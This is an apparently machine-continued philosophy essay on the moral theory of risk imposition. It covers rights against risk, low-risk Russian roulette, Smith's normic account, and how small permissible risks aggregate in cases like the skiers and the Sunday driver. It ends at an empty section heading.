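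But it is hard to say which option the sleeper lost. Bowen points out that the sleeper was making no choices while the gun was at his head. Playing the game on a baby would be just as wrong, and a baby has no autonomy to limit. Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's later book for Jotwell, describes a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does, so it makes none of his choices less safe than the others.

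Simons also compares two ways of endangering a man in a chair. One is a gun that will kill him only if he sits still, which takes away one option. The other is a device that will kill him if he moves, which takes away every option but one. If he intends to stay in the chair, the gun is far more dangerous and seems the more serious wrong, even though the device would be worse if what mattered were the number of options taken away.

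Oberdiek could reply that a dead man has no options, so any risk of death threatens autonomy. That is true, but then loss of autonomy is one of the harms the act might cause, and we would still need to explain what is wrong with risking a harm that never occurs. The autonomy view may well identify an additional wrong in cases like the drunk driver's, but it does not explain what is wrong with the roulette.

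### Thomson's log

Thomson tests the Risk Thesis with a case she calls "log (no harm)". D is clearing his land, which borders a highway, and throws a log into the road without caring where it goes. C comes along later, sees the log in time and doesn't trip. D seems to have acted wrongly, and the Risk Thesis offers the simple explanation that he infringed C's claim not to be put at risk.

Other people besides C might have tripped over the log. C walks along the highway to work every morning, while E and F use it only sometimes. G was in Hong Kong that day, but he might have changed his plans, flown in, walked along the highway and fallen over the log. If people have a claim against every risk, however small, then D infringed a claim of G's, and of everyone else who could have reached the spot. Thomson would prefer a theory of rights that did not imply this.

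The High-Risk Thesis would exclude G, but Thomson doubts that we can apply it. It sets no threshold for how high a risk must be. There is also no single harm that D risked causing. C might have bruised a knee, broken an arm or broken his neck, and we cannot measure a risk without saying what it is a risk of. Thomson concludes that the risk D imposed on C has no size. Russian roulette is simpler, because the harm is death and its chance is the number of bullets divided by the number of chambers.

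She therefore explains the wrong without appealing to a claim. Playing roulette on someone is wrong because it imposes a high risk without justification. She argues that a probable harm can make an act impermissible even if the harm never happens, just as a probable benefit can help to justify an act even if the benefit never arrives.

This explanation doesn't work for the log, because C was never very likely to get hurt. Thomson thinks the law against dumping debris in the highway matters most in that case. The law exists partly because the danger to everybody rises dramatically if people are generally allowed to dump debris, though it also prevents nuisance and keeps traffic moving. If the town had set aside a stretch of highway for dumping, she says, D would have done nothing wrong by throwing a log onto it, even if C chose to walk there every day.

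Thomson is surely right that a rule can make an act wrong even when the act itself adds very little danger. But she may overstate the law's role. Someone who leaves a log on a dark road in a country with no law against it still seems careless. Designating a dumping ground also changes the facts, since people who walk there know to look out for logs.

Thomson's account of the roulette case has two gaps. She holds that the player acted wrongly because the risk was high, so she still has to say how high a risk must be to make an act wrong, although this threshold now belongs to the theory of what people ought to do rather than the theory of claims. Her account also gives the sleeper no special standing. If the player merely did something he ought not to have done, we need some other reason why the sleeper may use extreme force to stop him. The claim not to be killed can't be that reason, because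 the chamber was empty and the player was not going to kill anybody.

### McCarthy's defence of the Risk Thesis

McCarthy accepts the Risk Thesis in full, even though it gives claims to people as remote from danger as G. A project description from Stockholm University attributes the threat of paralysis to two assumptions, that rights are absolute and that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm risked. McCarthy's theory relies on neither assumption.

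He argues that rights are not absolute, because a patient may take somebody else's drug to stay alive. He borrows from Thomson what he calls the Trade-off Idea, roughly that a person may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. He calculates the burden of a risk by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results.

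For example, a one-in-ten chance of a 10-unit harm is as great a burden as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a 100-unit harm, or the certainty of a 1-unit harm. If someone has a one-in-ten chance of a 10-unit harm and a one-in-ten chance of a 20-unit harm, and cannot suffer both, the burden is 1 + 2 = 3 units, the same as a one-in-ten chance of a 30-unit harm.

The same sum can measure the size of D's risk. Suppose a bruise counts as one unit, a broken arm as 1,000 and death as a million, and C had a 1-in-100 chance of the bruise, a 1-in-10,000 chance of the broken arm and a 1-in-10-million chance of death. The burden on C was then 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.21 units, about a fifth of a bruise. If G was a million times less likely to trip, the burden on him was about two ten-millionths of a unit. So a risk can have a size even when it isn't a risk of any one harm. The calculation needs a common scale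 for bruises, broken arms and deaths, which McCarthy assumes we have.

On this theory, the greater the burden, the more good is needed to justify a risk. The pleasure of an ordinary drive is enough to justify the small risk it imposes. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a critically injured passenger to hospital. McCarthy thinks that, outside special cases like self-defence, no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation. G has a claim against D, but almost any benefit would outweigh it.

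If the burden varies smoothly in this way, it is unclear why we would want a threshold. Suppose the High-Risk Thesis sets one at one in 500,000. Then a risk just above the threshold infringes a right, while a nearly identical risk just below it does not. Nozick noted that property rights have no such threshold. A threshold also makes it difficult to count small risks to many people, as when a polluter spreads the risk by using a river rather than a pond. But anyone who thinks rights must be hard to override needs some threshold, because otherwise the right would again forbid almost everything we do.

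McCarthy even gives up the Harm Thesis as a separate principle. He treats knowingly harming someone as imposing a risk of harm with a probability of one, so the Risk Thesis already covers it. He can do this because he judges permissibility by expected rather than actual consequences, whereas Thomson's case for the Harm Thesis depends on what actually happens.

The usual objection to McCarthy is that he makes rights too easy to outweigh. Smith calls this the "cheapening of rights", a phrase taken from the philosopher Fei Song. Smith points out that the reasons for making toast are fairly trivial, so if they outweigh the neighbours' rights, those rights must be even more trivial. Many philosophers think of rights as trumps, meaning at the very least that some considerations can never outweigh them. If the pleasure of toast is one of those considerations, the Risk Thesis forbids making toast,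 even though rights are not absolute.

In *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions*, Song (2019) therefore separates the risk impositions that infringe rights from those that don't, and calls the resulting view the Sophisticated High-risk Thesis. McCarthy would rather accept trivial infringements, and suspects that they bother us only because we still half believe that rights are absolute. He also thinks people take risks less seriously than they should, especially very small risks imposed on very many people.

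Some of this disagreement is about how to use the word "right". If G's claim never affects what D may do, we lose nothing by rejecting McCarthy's view that G has it. A tiny claim makes a practical difference only if it can combine with others, so the case for the Risk Thesis depends heavily on whether small claims add up.

### Low-risk Russian roulette

Suppose that McCarthy's Sunday driver could get the same pleasure by pointing a gun with a million chambers, one of them loaded, at Jones and pulling the trigger. This would impose the same burden on Jones as the drive, one unit if death counts as a million, and produce the same good, yet only the drive seems permissible.

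Smith gives a similar case using ordinary revolvers. Someone puts a bullet in one chamber of a revolver, mixes that revolver with many empty ones, picks one at random and fires it at the sleeper. With 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, the chance of death is one in 600,000. With about 167 million, it is roughly one in a billion, similar to the risk from making toast.

The High-Risk Thesis cannot explain why this is wrong, because wherever we set the threshold, enough revolvers will bring the risk below it. The Risk Thesis implies that the player infringes a right, but it implies the same of the driver, and the Trade-off Idea gives the same verdict on both.

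McCarthy replies by revising the Trade-off Idea to take intentions into account. The roulette player intends to put Jones at risk, whereas the driver merely foresees the risk, and many moral philosophers think an intended bad outcome is harder to justify than a merely foreseen one. McCarthy adds that this distinction plausibly applies only to outcomes that infringe rights. If so, a supporter of the High-Risk Thesis cannot use it here, because on that view so small a risk infringes no right. Smith reports that Sune Holm defends a variant on which the player's reasons for acting include the fact that the act endangers the victim.

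Smith answers with two cases. In one, A's toaster is broken, and somebody offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on B. A wants only the toast and may even regret the risk, but he acts hardly any better than if he had wanted to endanger B. In the other, A uses his toaster solely to impose a tiny risk of death on B next door. This is malicious, but B may not break A's fingers or even smash the toaster to stop him. If intention made the difference, we would expect to judge these cases the other way round.

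One could object that the hungry A does intend the risk, as his means of getting toast. Smith doubts this, because A's means is playing the game, and it is less clear that he needs the risk itself. We can avoid the objection by supposing that the person with the toast only wants to see A pull the trigger and does not care whether any of the revolvers is loaded. A then has no use for the risk, but what he does is still outrageous. The malicious toast-maker is an even harder case for McCarthy, because he clearly intends the risk and we still don't treat him like someone who fires a gun at a sleeper.

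Smith says of the hungry A that being willing to impose such a risk for a trivial payoff is little better than wanting to impose it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because people who make toast are also willing to impose a risk for a trivial payoff, and with enough revolvers the risk A imposes is equal to theirs.

Nozick suggested that Russian roulette differs from activities like driving and mining because it has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith finds this unpromising, because making toast would be no worse if hardly anybody owned a toaster, and Russian roulette would be little or no better if it were a cherished local tradition.

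### Normal and abnormal outcomes

Smith concludes that we have been measuring the wrong kind of risk. If the sleeper died, nobody would need a special explanation, because the bullet had to be somewhere and the chamber under the hammer was as normal a place for it as any other. Similarly, nobody needs to explain why the winning lottery numbers were 10, 7, 13, 8, 25 and 19, although that result was extremely improbable. But if a neighbour died because A made toast, we would ask how that could have happened. The answer might involve faulty wiring, something flammable by the toaster and A's failure to raise the alarm.

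On what Smith calls the normic account, the risk that an act will cause a harm depends on how abnormal that result would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. Smith ranks possible worlds, or complete ways that things could be, by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank zero. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes it, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act takes place. If the most normal worlds in which A makes toast have rank zero, and the most normal in which the toast causes a fatal fire have rank seven, the abnormality of the fire is seven. The abnormality of a death by roulette is zero, however many revolvers there are.

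Smith proposes the Normic High Risk Thesis, which says we have a right that others not act in ways that would harm us with an abnormality below some threshold. With a threshold of three, for example, the roulette would infringe this right but the toast would not. A fatal crash on a careful Sunday drive would also need explaining, perhaps by a burst tyre, so the drive presumably doesn't infringe the right either. The table shows which acts infringe a right under the ordinary High-Risk Thesis with a threshold of one in 500,000.

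| Act | Chance of death | Risk Thesis | High-Risk Thesis | Smith's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette, one six-chamber revolver | 1 in 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roulette, a million chambers | 1 in a million | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sunday drive | 1 in a million | Yes | No | No |
| Making toast | 1 in a billion | Yes | No | No |

Only Smith's proposal separates low-risk roulette from the drive. He accepts that probability matters, since it explains why using twice as many revolvers makes the game less bad. But normalcy explains why the game is never as innocent as making toast, however many revolvers are used.

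It is less clear why rights should depend on normalcy. Smith's answer, which he calls speculative, appeals to responsibility. If making toast causes a fatal fire, A is only partly responsible because the faulty wiring is also to blame, while a roulette player is fully responsible for a death. But reduced responsibility may only give A an excuse, which would not prove that the neighbour had no claim before the fire.

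The verdicts also depend on how we describe the act. A fatal fire is an abnormal result of switching on a toaster, but perhaps quite a normal result of switching on one with a frayed cord next to a curtain. Smith concedes that a complete theory would need a more principled way of choosing the description. Similarly, the verdict in Day's End depends on whether the coincidences that produced the lightning were part of what the man at the switch did or something that interfered with it.

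A more direct counterexample involves two stoves, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing the neighbour when lit. The first can kill only through a rare series of faults. The second has a truly random igniter, and one result in a billion sets off an explosion. That result would need no more explanation than a set of lottery numbers, so on Smith's view lighting the second stove infringes the neighbour's right and lighting the first does not. But it is hard to see why the neighbour should care which stove is next door.

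The opposite problem arises when a harm is abnormal but likely. Smith imagines a polluted river behind a high fence, where it could poison only trespassers, but with enough people living nearby, somebody will probably trespass. He suggests that we might accept both thresholds, so that an act infringes a right if the harm is either too probable or not abnormal enough. That would help with some of these cases, but we would again have to decide how high a probability is too high.

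Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* also defends a decision theory in which abnormality, rather than low probability, determines which possibilities people may ignore. The paper replies to three objections from Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson and outlines ways the theory might be modified.

Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson object to the normic account partly because risks add up, which they don't on Smith's 2024 version. If every drive past Jones's house could kill him only through some abnormal accident, his death at some point in a thousand drives is just as abnormal as his death on a single drive, though it is nearly a thousand times as probable. Smith (2026) argues in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* that reinterpreting the theory, especially what it counts as maximal risk, can avoid their criticisms "to an extent". Without some such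 change, a right based only on normalcy gives Jones no more protection from someone who drives past every Sunday for fifty years than from someone who does it once.

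## If each act in a series is permissible, can the series be wrong?

Jones seems to have a stronger complaint against someone who drives past every Sunday for fifty years than against someone who drives past once. *Rights and Risk* (McKerlie, 1986) credits the philosopher David Lewis with the term "repeated non-offenses" for what the regular driver does. These are risky acts by one person, each below the permitted level of risk, that together put a single victim at high risk.

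At one in a million per trip, 2,600 trips add up to a 0.26 per cent chance that the driver kills Jones. Suppose that the pleasure of the drives can justify at most a one-in-a-thousand risk to his life. Each trip carries only a thousandth of that limit, so no trip seems wrong when checked on its own, but the accumulated risk passes the limit in the twentieth year.

McKerlie thinks it fairly easy to argue that a driver whose repeated trips all endanger one person, Jones, infringes Jones's rights. Theories of rights are usually applied to particular acts by particular people, but he considers this less fundamental than the idea that acts must be judged by the claims of individuals. Since Jones bears all the danger, a rights theorist could consider the trips together and still keep the more fundamental idea. The case is harder when each act endangers a different person.

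### The skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raised the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a case about two skiers. (Michael Smith is not the Martin Smith of the normic account.) In the version Tarsney gives in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, the skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Your moral theory requires you to kill a skier who is trying to murder the people below, but forbids killing one who is unaware of the danger, however many lives that would save. You can't be sure which kind either skier is.

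On the threshold view, you may not shoot a skier if the chance that he is innocent exceeds some limit. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and each of the two skiers has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Then you ought to shoot the skier on the left, and you ought to shoot the skier on the right. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 per cent, so shooting both carries a 7.84 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. That is over the limit, so it seems that you ought not to shoot both.

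With seventeen such skiers, an innocent death is more likely than not. A stricter limit does not help, because two independent risks just under any limit below 100 per cent will together exceed it.

Jackson and Smith add that you might be a good enough shot to kill both skiers with one bullet. This looks like a single act with a 7.84 per cent risk, and it would be very strange if you were allowed to shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

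### Where the paradox lies

Agglomeration is the principle that if one ought to do A and ought to do B, one ought to do both. The threshold view appears to violate it. A defender might reply that shooting is only permitted, not required, and that acts permissible individually are not always permissible together. For example, a guest may take either of the last two slices of cake, but not both. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the example of a bomb-disposal officer who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but will set it off by cutting both.

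In these examples, acting on one permission removes the other. Huemer therefore proposes a more careful principle, which he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If it is appropriate to do A *whether or not* one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The cake and bomb examples do not refute this principle. For instance, an officer who has cut the blue wire must not cut the red one.

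The skiers seem to be a counterexample if the threshold view is true. Shooting the skier on the left doesn't make the skier on the right more likely to be innocent or change how many people are in the path of the other avalanche. To escape the paradox, one has to deny that each shot is permissible, deny that the pair is impermissible, deny that one shot remains permissible when the other is also taken, or give up Huemer's principle.

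### Huemer's case against every threshold

Huemer thinks we should give up absolute prohibitions instead. Suppose it is wrong to punish someone known to be innocent, whatever good would come of it. If the prohibition covers any risk of punishing the innocent, the courts have to close. If it covers only cases where innocence is certain, it never applies, because no court is ever completely certain. The remaining option is to set a limit on the risk somewhere in between, and that leads to the paradox. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, finds much the same choices in earlier work by Shelly Kagan, who objected that any such limit would be arbitrary.

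An absolutist might try to avoid the problem by prohibiting only the intentional killing of innocent people. The prohibition would then not cover shooting the skier, because you intend to shoot a skier but not an innocent one. Huemer replies that a pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrendering could offer a similar defence, since the plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. If this defence fails, it must be wrong to kill people intentionally when one has good enough reason to believe them innocent, and we again need to know how much reason is enough.

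Another reply applies the limit to sequences of acts, so that shooting one skier leaves little permissible risk for shooting the other. Huemer tests this with a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit. If the limit is 5 per cent, the court requires a chance of one in 20,000, which is far stricter than any real court. Yet in a million convictions it would punish about fifty innocent people on average, and the chance of punishing none would be practically zero. To keep the accumulated risk below 5 per cent, the court could convict only when the chance of innocence was about one in 19.5 million or less.

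Huemer's own solution gives every moral reason a finite weight. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. If killing an innocent skier is as bad as letting a hundred people die, a 4 per cent chance of killing one counts as four deaths, against the ten lives that the shot saves. Two shots count as eight deaths against twenty lives saved. Because both totals double, the pair is justified whenever each shot is.

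This removes the paradox, but it also means that Lewis's driver can never take too many trips. If the pleasure of one trip outweighs its risk, the pleasure of a million trips outweighs their combined risk, even though a million trips would probably kill Jones. McCarthy, who weighs risks in a similar way, would presumably reject this conclusion, since he thinks that hardly anything could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation. But then he has to explain what is wrong with giving Jones the same dose in thousands of tiny instalments, each for a sufficient reason. A theory with no explicit threshold can still face the problem if it limits what benefits can justify.

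### A separate claim for each person

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith by denying that the pair of shots is impermissible. Their argument, as Tenenbaum explains it in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), is that claims belong to particular people. Each skier can object if you are not sure enough about him, but there is no combined person who has a further claim. If you are sure enough about each skier, nobody has a complaint about the 7.84 per cent, whether you use one bullet or two.

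This explains well why courts may keep convicting people even though they will eventually make mistakes. But Huemer points out that it does not save his principle when both acts endanger the same person. Two risks to Jones can each fall just below the limit while their total exceeds it. The individualist can at least explain why the total matters in that case, since Jones bears all of it.

A more serious difficulty is that the view seems to permit far too much. Tenenbaum imagines a man who wants to drive to a shop for running shoes. City officials tell him that driving now will release a virus that spreads across the earth until it reaches the one person who is not immune at that moment, and kills that person. The drive is almost certain to kill somebody, but each person's risk is only about one in seven billion. That is presumably lower than the risk to a passenger on an ordinary trip to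 the shop, yet driving is surely impermissible.

Huemer has a similar case in which a soldier can end a war in two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the only limit is a 10 per cent risk to any one person, he has to let the computer destroy a city. So a limit on the risk to each individual cannot be the only limit, though it may be one of them.

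### Counting choices instead of bullets

Tarsney tries to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary. He relies on stochastic dominance, which compares two options without multiplying values by probabilities. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both tickets have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2.

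In Tarsney's main example, you have tickets to a game but vaguely remember promising to help your friend Petunia paint her house. The game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any loss, which Tarsney represents with plus and minus infinity. If there is a 50 per cent chance that you promised, the options compare as follows.

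| Chance of a result at least as good as | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise (−∞) | 100% | 100% |
| Painting without having promised (+5) | 100% | 50% |
| Enjoying the game without having promised (+20) | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise (+∞) | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some, so you ought to paint. If the chance that you promised is only 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of a result worth at least 20, while painting has a 49 per cent chance, and neither option dominates. The lowest chance of having promised at which painting dominates is therefore 50 per cent. If there is also a one-in-three chance that your team loses, which would make the game worth −10, that minimum falls to 40 per cent.

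These limits have a principled basis, but they are far too high for killing. Tarsney admits that a judge should not be content with a 49 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent, and he offers dominance only as a minimum standard of caution. Dominance does not explain why anyone should set the limit at 5 per cent. It also does not remove the paradox, because two shots, each with a 49 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, together have a 74 per cent chance of killing at least one.

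Tarsney proposes Minimalism, which applies the limit on risk only to single choices. The moral status of a pair of choices then depends only on the status of each choice. If you ought to take each shot, you ought to take both, whatever the combined risk. He thinks this fits theories with strict prohibitions. Such theories typically forbid telling a lie now even to prevent yourself from telling five equally bad lies later, so they already rule out trading off one choice against another.

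Minimalism can also account for the single-bullet case. Tarsney compares it to a machine with four buttons. One sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, another steals $1,000 from a large corporation for charity, a third does both, and the fourth does neither. Someone who presses the third button makes two choices with one movement, whether to lie and whether to steal. Likewise, a person who shoots both skiers with one bullet has made two choices.

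But suppose you can't shoot the skiers separately, and must either kill both with one bullet or let all twenty people die. The theory forbids this single shot, which carries a 7.84 per cent risk. It would permit the shot only if you could have killed just one of the skiers instead. Tarsney calls this "extremely counterintuitive", and it is hard to see how an option you would not have used could matter so much to the skiers or to the people below.

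Tarsney accepts this result because he thinks absolutists have no better place to stop in the following series of cases. It seems permissible to take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each do it once, though the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is 99.996 per cent. It then seems that one person may do it a thousand times, whether over a lifetime, all at once, or by pressing one master button. The next cases remove the individual buttons, then make it certain that exactly ten innocent people will die, then reveal their names. In the last case, someone knowingly kills ten innocent people to save ten thousand. Tarsney would stop where the individual buttons are removed. Minimalism does not seem able to fully defend absolute prohibitions against his argument.

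### When many acts make up one

Minimalism would also allow Lewis's driver to go past as often as he likes. Tenenbaum thinks we sometimes have to judge the series as well as each act. It is wrong to take a 66.7 per cent chance of killing Mary by firing a six-chamber revolver with four bullets in it at her. Firing six of these revolvers at her with one bullet in each is no better, since the chance of killing her is still 66.5 per cent. Firing 220 revolvers, each with 200 chambers and one bullet, would be no better either.

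Tenenbaum opposes what he calls the multiplicative model, on which the rightness of an act depends on multiplying probabilities by values. Multiplying makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of some value as possible, but he thinks that moral rules apply to kinds of intentional action, such as killing people or endangering them. Suppose you can rescue three people in one bay with a 98 per cent chance of success, or three in a second bay with a 97 per cent chance. Tenenbaum thinks you may toss a coin to give everyone a fair chance, even with twenty people in each bay. This is hard to explain on the multiplicative model, because the expected number of extra lives lost by choosing the second bay rises with the number of people in each.

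He suggests that you may kill an attacker only if you *know* that he is a culpable aggressor. Each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, so you presumably do not know that either is culpable, and you may not shoot either of them. This avoids the paradox, but it requires you to let twenty people die when you could very probably have saved them without killing anyone innocent.

A related problem arises for knowledge. A soldier may know each time he fires that his target is a combatant, and yet know that in a long enough war he will make a mistake. Going to war then does not seem permissible, even though each shot does. Tenenbaum concludes that a series can be wrong even if every act in it is permissible, and so rejects the principle that Huemer defends.

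He illustrates this with a man who takes his dog to work at a large company, where one unknown colleague is severely allergic to dogs. The dog could harm the colleague only if they were stuck in a lift together, which is so unlikely that bringing the dog is permissible. But then the man gets a job operating the lift and spends all day in it with the dog. Each ride is as safe as before, but the accumulated risk is now significant. If an accident had happened when he rode only occasionally, he could have called it a tragic coincidence, but as the lift operator he could not, because the colleague could reply that it was bound to happen sooner or later.

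Tenenbaum sees the same pattern in choices that concern only oneself. It can be reasonable to cycle to a concert through dangerous traffic, and also reasonable, after getting a job at the venue, to decide against cycling there every day for ten years. Someone with that policy can still cycle there now and then. Similarly, the Sunday driver's first few trips seem innocent even if it is wrong to keep making them for fifty years.

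It is much less clear how to act on the view. The lift operator needs to know when to leave the dog at home, and every day seems a reasonable day to make an exception. Tenenbaum says that the wrongness of a series can pass to each act when there would be no point in doing the act only once, as with fighting in a war. A Sunday drive doesn't meet this condition, because a single drive is enjoyable on its own. He also holds that setting up a court system is an "essentially different" act from holding trials, whereas firing six revolvers is not essentially different from firing one. Both verdicts are plausible, but he gives no general test for when acts combine into an essentially different one.

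### Capping benefits and filtering risks

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, shows that part of the trouble comes from assessing an act without considering the alternatives. In his example, a society can secure its future happiness by running a small risk every week that a child will live in torture. He proves that a theory that sets the forbidden level of risk by looking at the act alone cannot meet four conditions together: giving a verdict on every act, permitting some risks, forbidding some acts that are not certain to do wrong, and treating morally equivalent acts alike. These conditions conflict because the permitted weekly risks, when described as one long act, eventually add up to a forbidden level of risk.

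Two kinds of rule can meet these conditions by comparing the available acts. The first ranks acts by how well they can be expected to respect people, and uses other benefits only to break ties. Under this rule, it is easy to show that accumulating small risks is wrong, but taking each small risk is wrong too. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who follows such a rule without ignoring small probabilities will refuse to drive even a very safe car to work if staying at home is slightly safer.

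The other rule caps the total value of benefits when they compete with people's rights. Suppose killing an innocent person has a value of −10 million and benefits can never be worth more than 1,000. Then no benefit can justify more than a one-in-10,000 risk of killing. Now suppose two acts each carry a one-in-20,000 risk, which is an expected harm of 500, and either act alone would produce a benefit worth 600. Each act is justified on its own. But because of the cap, the two benefits together might be worth only 850, while the expected harm is 1,000. Once you have done one of the acts, the other adds 250 in benefits and 500 in expected harm.

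Like the slices of cake, each act is therefore permissible only if you don't do the other, so Huemer's principle no longer applies. This solves the problem, provided that the cap covers both acts together. But it does so by making the second benefit worth less, and Barrington shows how that can go wrong. In his example, a charity's president will save five million lives by going to work, and can save one more by taking a car that costs a dollar more to drive. Because the value of saving lives is already close to its cap, the additional life counts for less than the dollar.

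Lee-Stronach defends the cap by arguing that good done by wronging someone loses some or all of its moral value. That is plausible when a society secures its happiness by torturing a child, but it does not explain why rescuing the people under one avalanche should matter less because you have just rescued the people under another.

Barrington's alternative is Filtered Maximization. The agent first scores each act by how badly it can be expected to violate their duties, and rules out any act that scores below a fixed minimum. They then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. If a killing scores −10 million and the minimum is −1,000, driving a car with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone scores −10 and remains an option. Driving an unsafe car with more than a one-in-10,000 chance is ruled out, however useful the trip. Among the remaining cars, a safer one still ranks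 above an equally convenient but more dangerous one.

This gives sensible results for single acts but does not solve the skier case. A limit of 5 per cent corresponds to a minimum score of −500,000. Each shot scores −400,000 and passes, while killing both skiers with one bullet scores −800,000 and fails.

Barrington also describes a way around the filter. You aim a revolver at Amber with bullets in 99 of its 100 chambers. If the empty chamber is under the hammer, many other people will die unless you pull the trigger. If any other chamber is there, pulling it will kill Amber and save nobody. The filter forbids pulling the trigger. But you could toss fourteen coins and decide to pull it only if all of them land heads. That reduces the chance of killing her to about one in 16,500, which the filter allows. Barrington finds this hard to justify. The problem is worse if you can repeat the procedure,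 spinning the cylinder afresh each time. After about 11,500 repetitions, you will more likely than not have killed Amber, although each one passed the filter.

### A million stove-lightings

Thomson's objective "ought" avoids the skier paradox. If neither shot kills an innocent person, the two shots together don't kill one either. On this view the 7.84 per cent chance is irrelevant, because permissibility depends on who the skiers really are.

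If a catering company lights its stoves a million times, each time with a one-in-a-million risk of killing a neighbour, the chance of at least one death is 63.2 per cent. Suppose that only the 412,907th lighting kills a neighbour. On Thomson's 1990 view, the company ought not to have lit the stove that time, and it infringed the victim's claim by doing so. The other 999,999 lightings harmed nobody and, if the actual risks were as low as they seemed, were not wrong.

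The Means Principle suggests that the victim also had a claim against the whole series, since the company killed the victim by carrying it out. But the series was wrong only because it contained the fatal lighting. If every lighting had been safe, which had a 36.8 per cent chance, the series would have infringed nobody's claim not to be harmed. So the objective reading never implies that a series is wrong when every lighting in it is permissible.

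It is still no use as advice, because the managers can be sure of avoiding the fatal lighting only if they never cook. If the explosion depends on a truly random process, there may be no fact beforehand about which lighting will be fatal.

On the evidence-relative reading, no lighting was wrong, not even the fatal one. Yet the same evidence made a death more likely than not over the whole series. Tying "ought" to the evidence does not settle whether the company made a million small choices or one large choice to run its kitchens.

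### The act, the plan or the lifetime

If we judge only single acts, people can impose as much risk as they like by dividing it finely enough. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) describes someone who enters a quarantine ward without protection and has an 80 per cent chance of catching the disease within an hour. That averages about 0.02 per cent per second, which might seem too small to worry about.

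This trick doesn't work against his normic account, because catching the disease in a particular second would need no more explanation than catching it in the hour. The account also satisfies agglomeration. The abnormality of "one harm or the other" equals that of whichever harm is less abnormal, so if each harm is abnormal enough to permit its act, the two acts are also permissible together. The same feature makes it hard to condemn fifty years of Sunday drives on this account.

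Judging the plan seems better. The plan should include the acts a person can foresee doing, whether or not they resolved to do them all. A driver who decides afresh each week endangers Jones as much as one who settled on the habit at twenty. We still have to decide which acts belong together, whether they are a driver's Sunday trips, a court's trials or a company's successive AI releases.

The chance of at least one death is a poor measure of a large plan's risk, because it approaches 100 per cent for almost anything done often enough. By the same kind of measure, a court system that punishes fifty innocent people looks nearly the same as one that punishes fifty thousand. It is more informative to measure the risk the plan imposes on each person, and to compare the number of people it is expected to harm with its benefits. On those measures, shooting both skiers looks justified. Each has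 at most a 4 per cent chance of dying innocently, and the plan saves twenty people while causing an expected 0.08 innocent deaths.

For Jones, the relevant figure is his total risk from the driver. If the limit is one in a thousand, the driver may make about a thousand trips, on whichever Sundays he chooses. Each trip is then permissible only if he doesn't make too many others, as with the cake. We don't need to find a trip that was wrong in itself, and the case doesn't refute Huemer's principle, because the trips were never independent.

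A lifetime budget that covers everyone a person endangers is harder to defend. Huemer considers a juror who has already voted to convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence. With a lifetime limit of 5 per cent, this juror would have to be about 99 per cent sure of guilt in the next trial, while a new juror would need to be only 95 per cent sure. Tarsney likewise finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, simply because the other has used up more of a "moral risk budget". If you shot a skier last winter, you might have to let ten people die today, or hand the rifle to a colleague who has never used it, even though today's skier faces the same danger from either of you.

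Even with a single victim, it isn't obvious that past risks should count. Suppose the driver ignores the limit and has made 1,600 of his 2,600 trips without an accident. Those trips can no longer hurt Jones, and the remaining thousand carry a risk of only 0.1 per cent. If only future risks count, the plan was wrong when he began it, but he may now finish it. That would make the limit nearly useless, since a driver who kept disregarding his past trips could impose the full 0.26 per cent. The best reason to count past risks is that a limit protects Jones only if the driver keeps to it over the years.

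Past good luck can be evidence that a risk was lower than it seemed, but it does not earn anyone permission to take further risks. In the earlier example, a practice is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to kill two people per million acts. After a million acts without a death, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent, and the risk of the next act falls from one in a million to about one in 4.2 million. In Russian roulette, a run of empty clicks is not evidence of a lower risk if the player already knows how many chambers are loaded and spins the cylinder each time.

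## Is a risk easier to justify when it is spread over many people?

The Sunday driver endangers only Jones, so we can judge the driving by asking how much risk Jones has to accept. That test is harder to apply when a million people each bear a tiny part of the danger, because none of them has much to complain of even though one of them will probably die.

### The pond and the river

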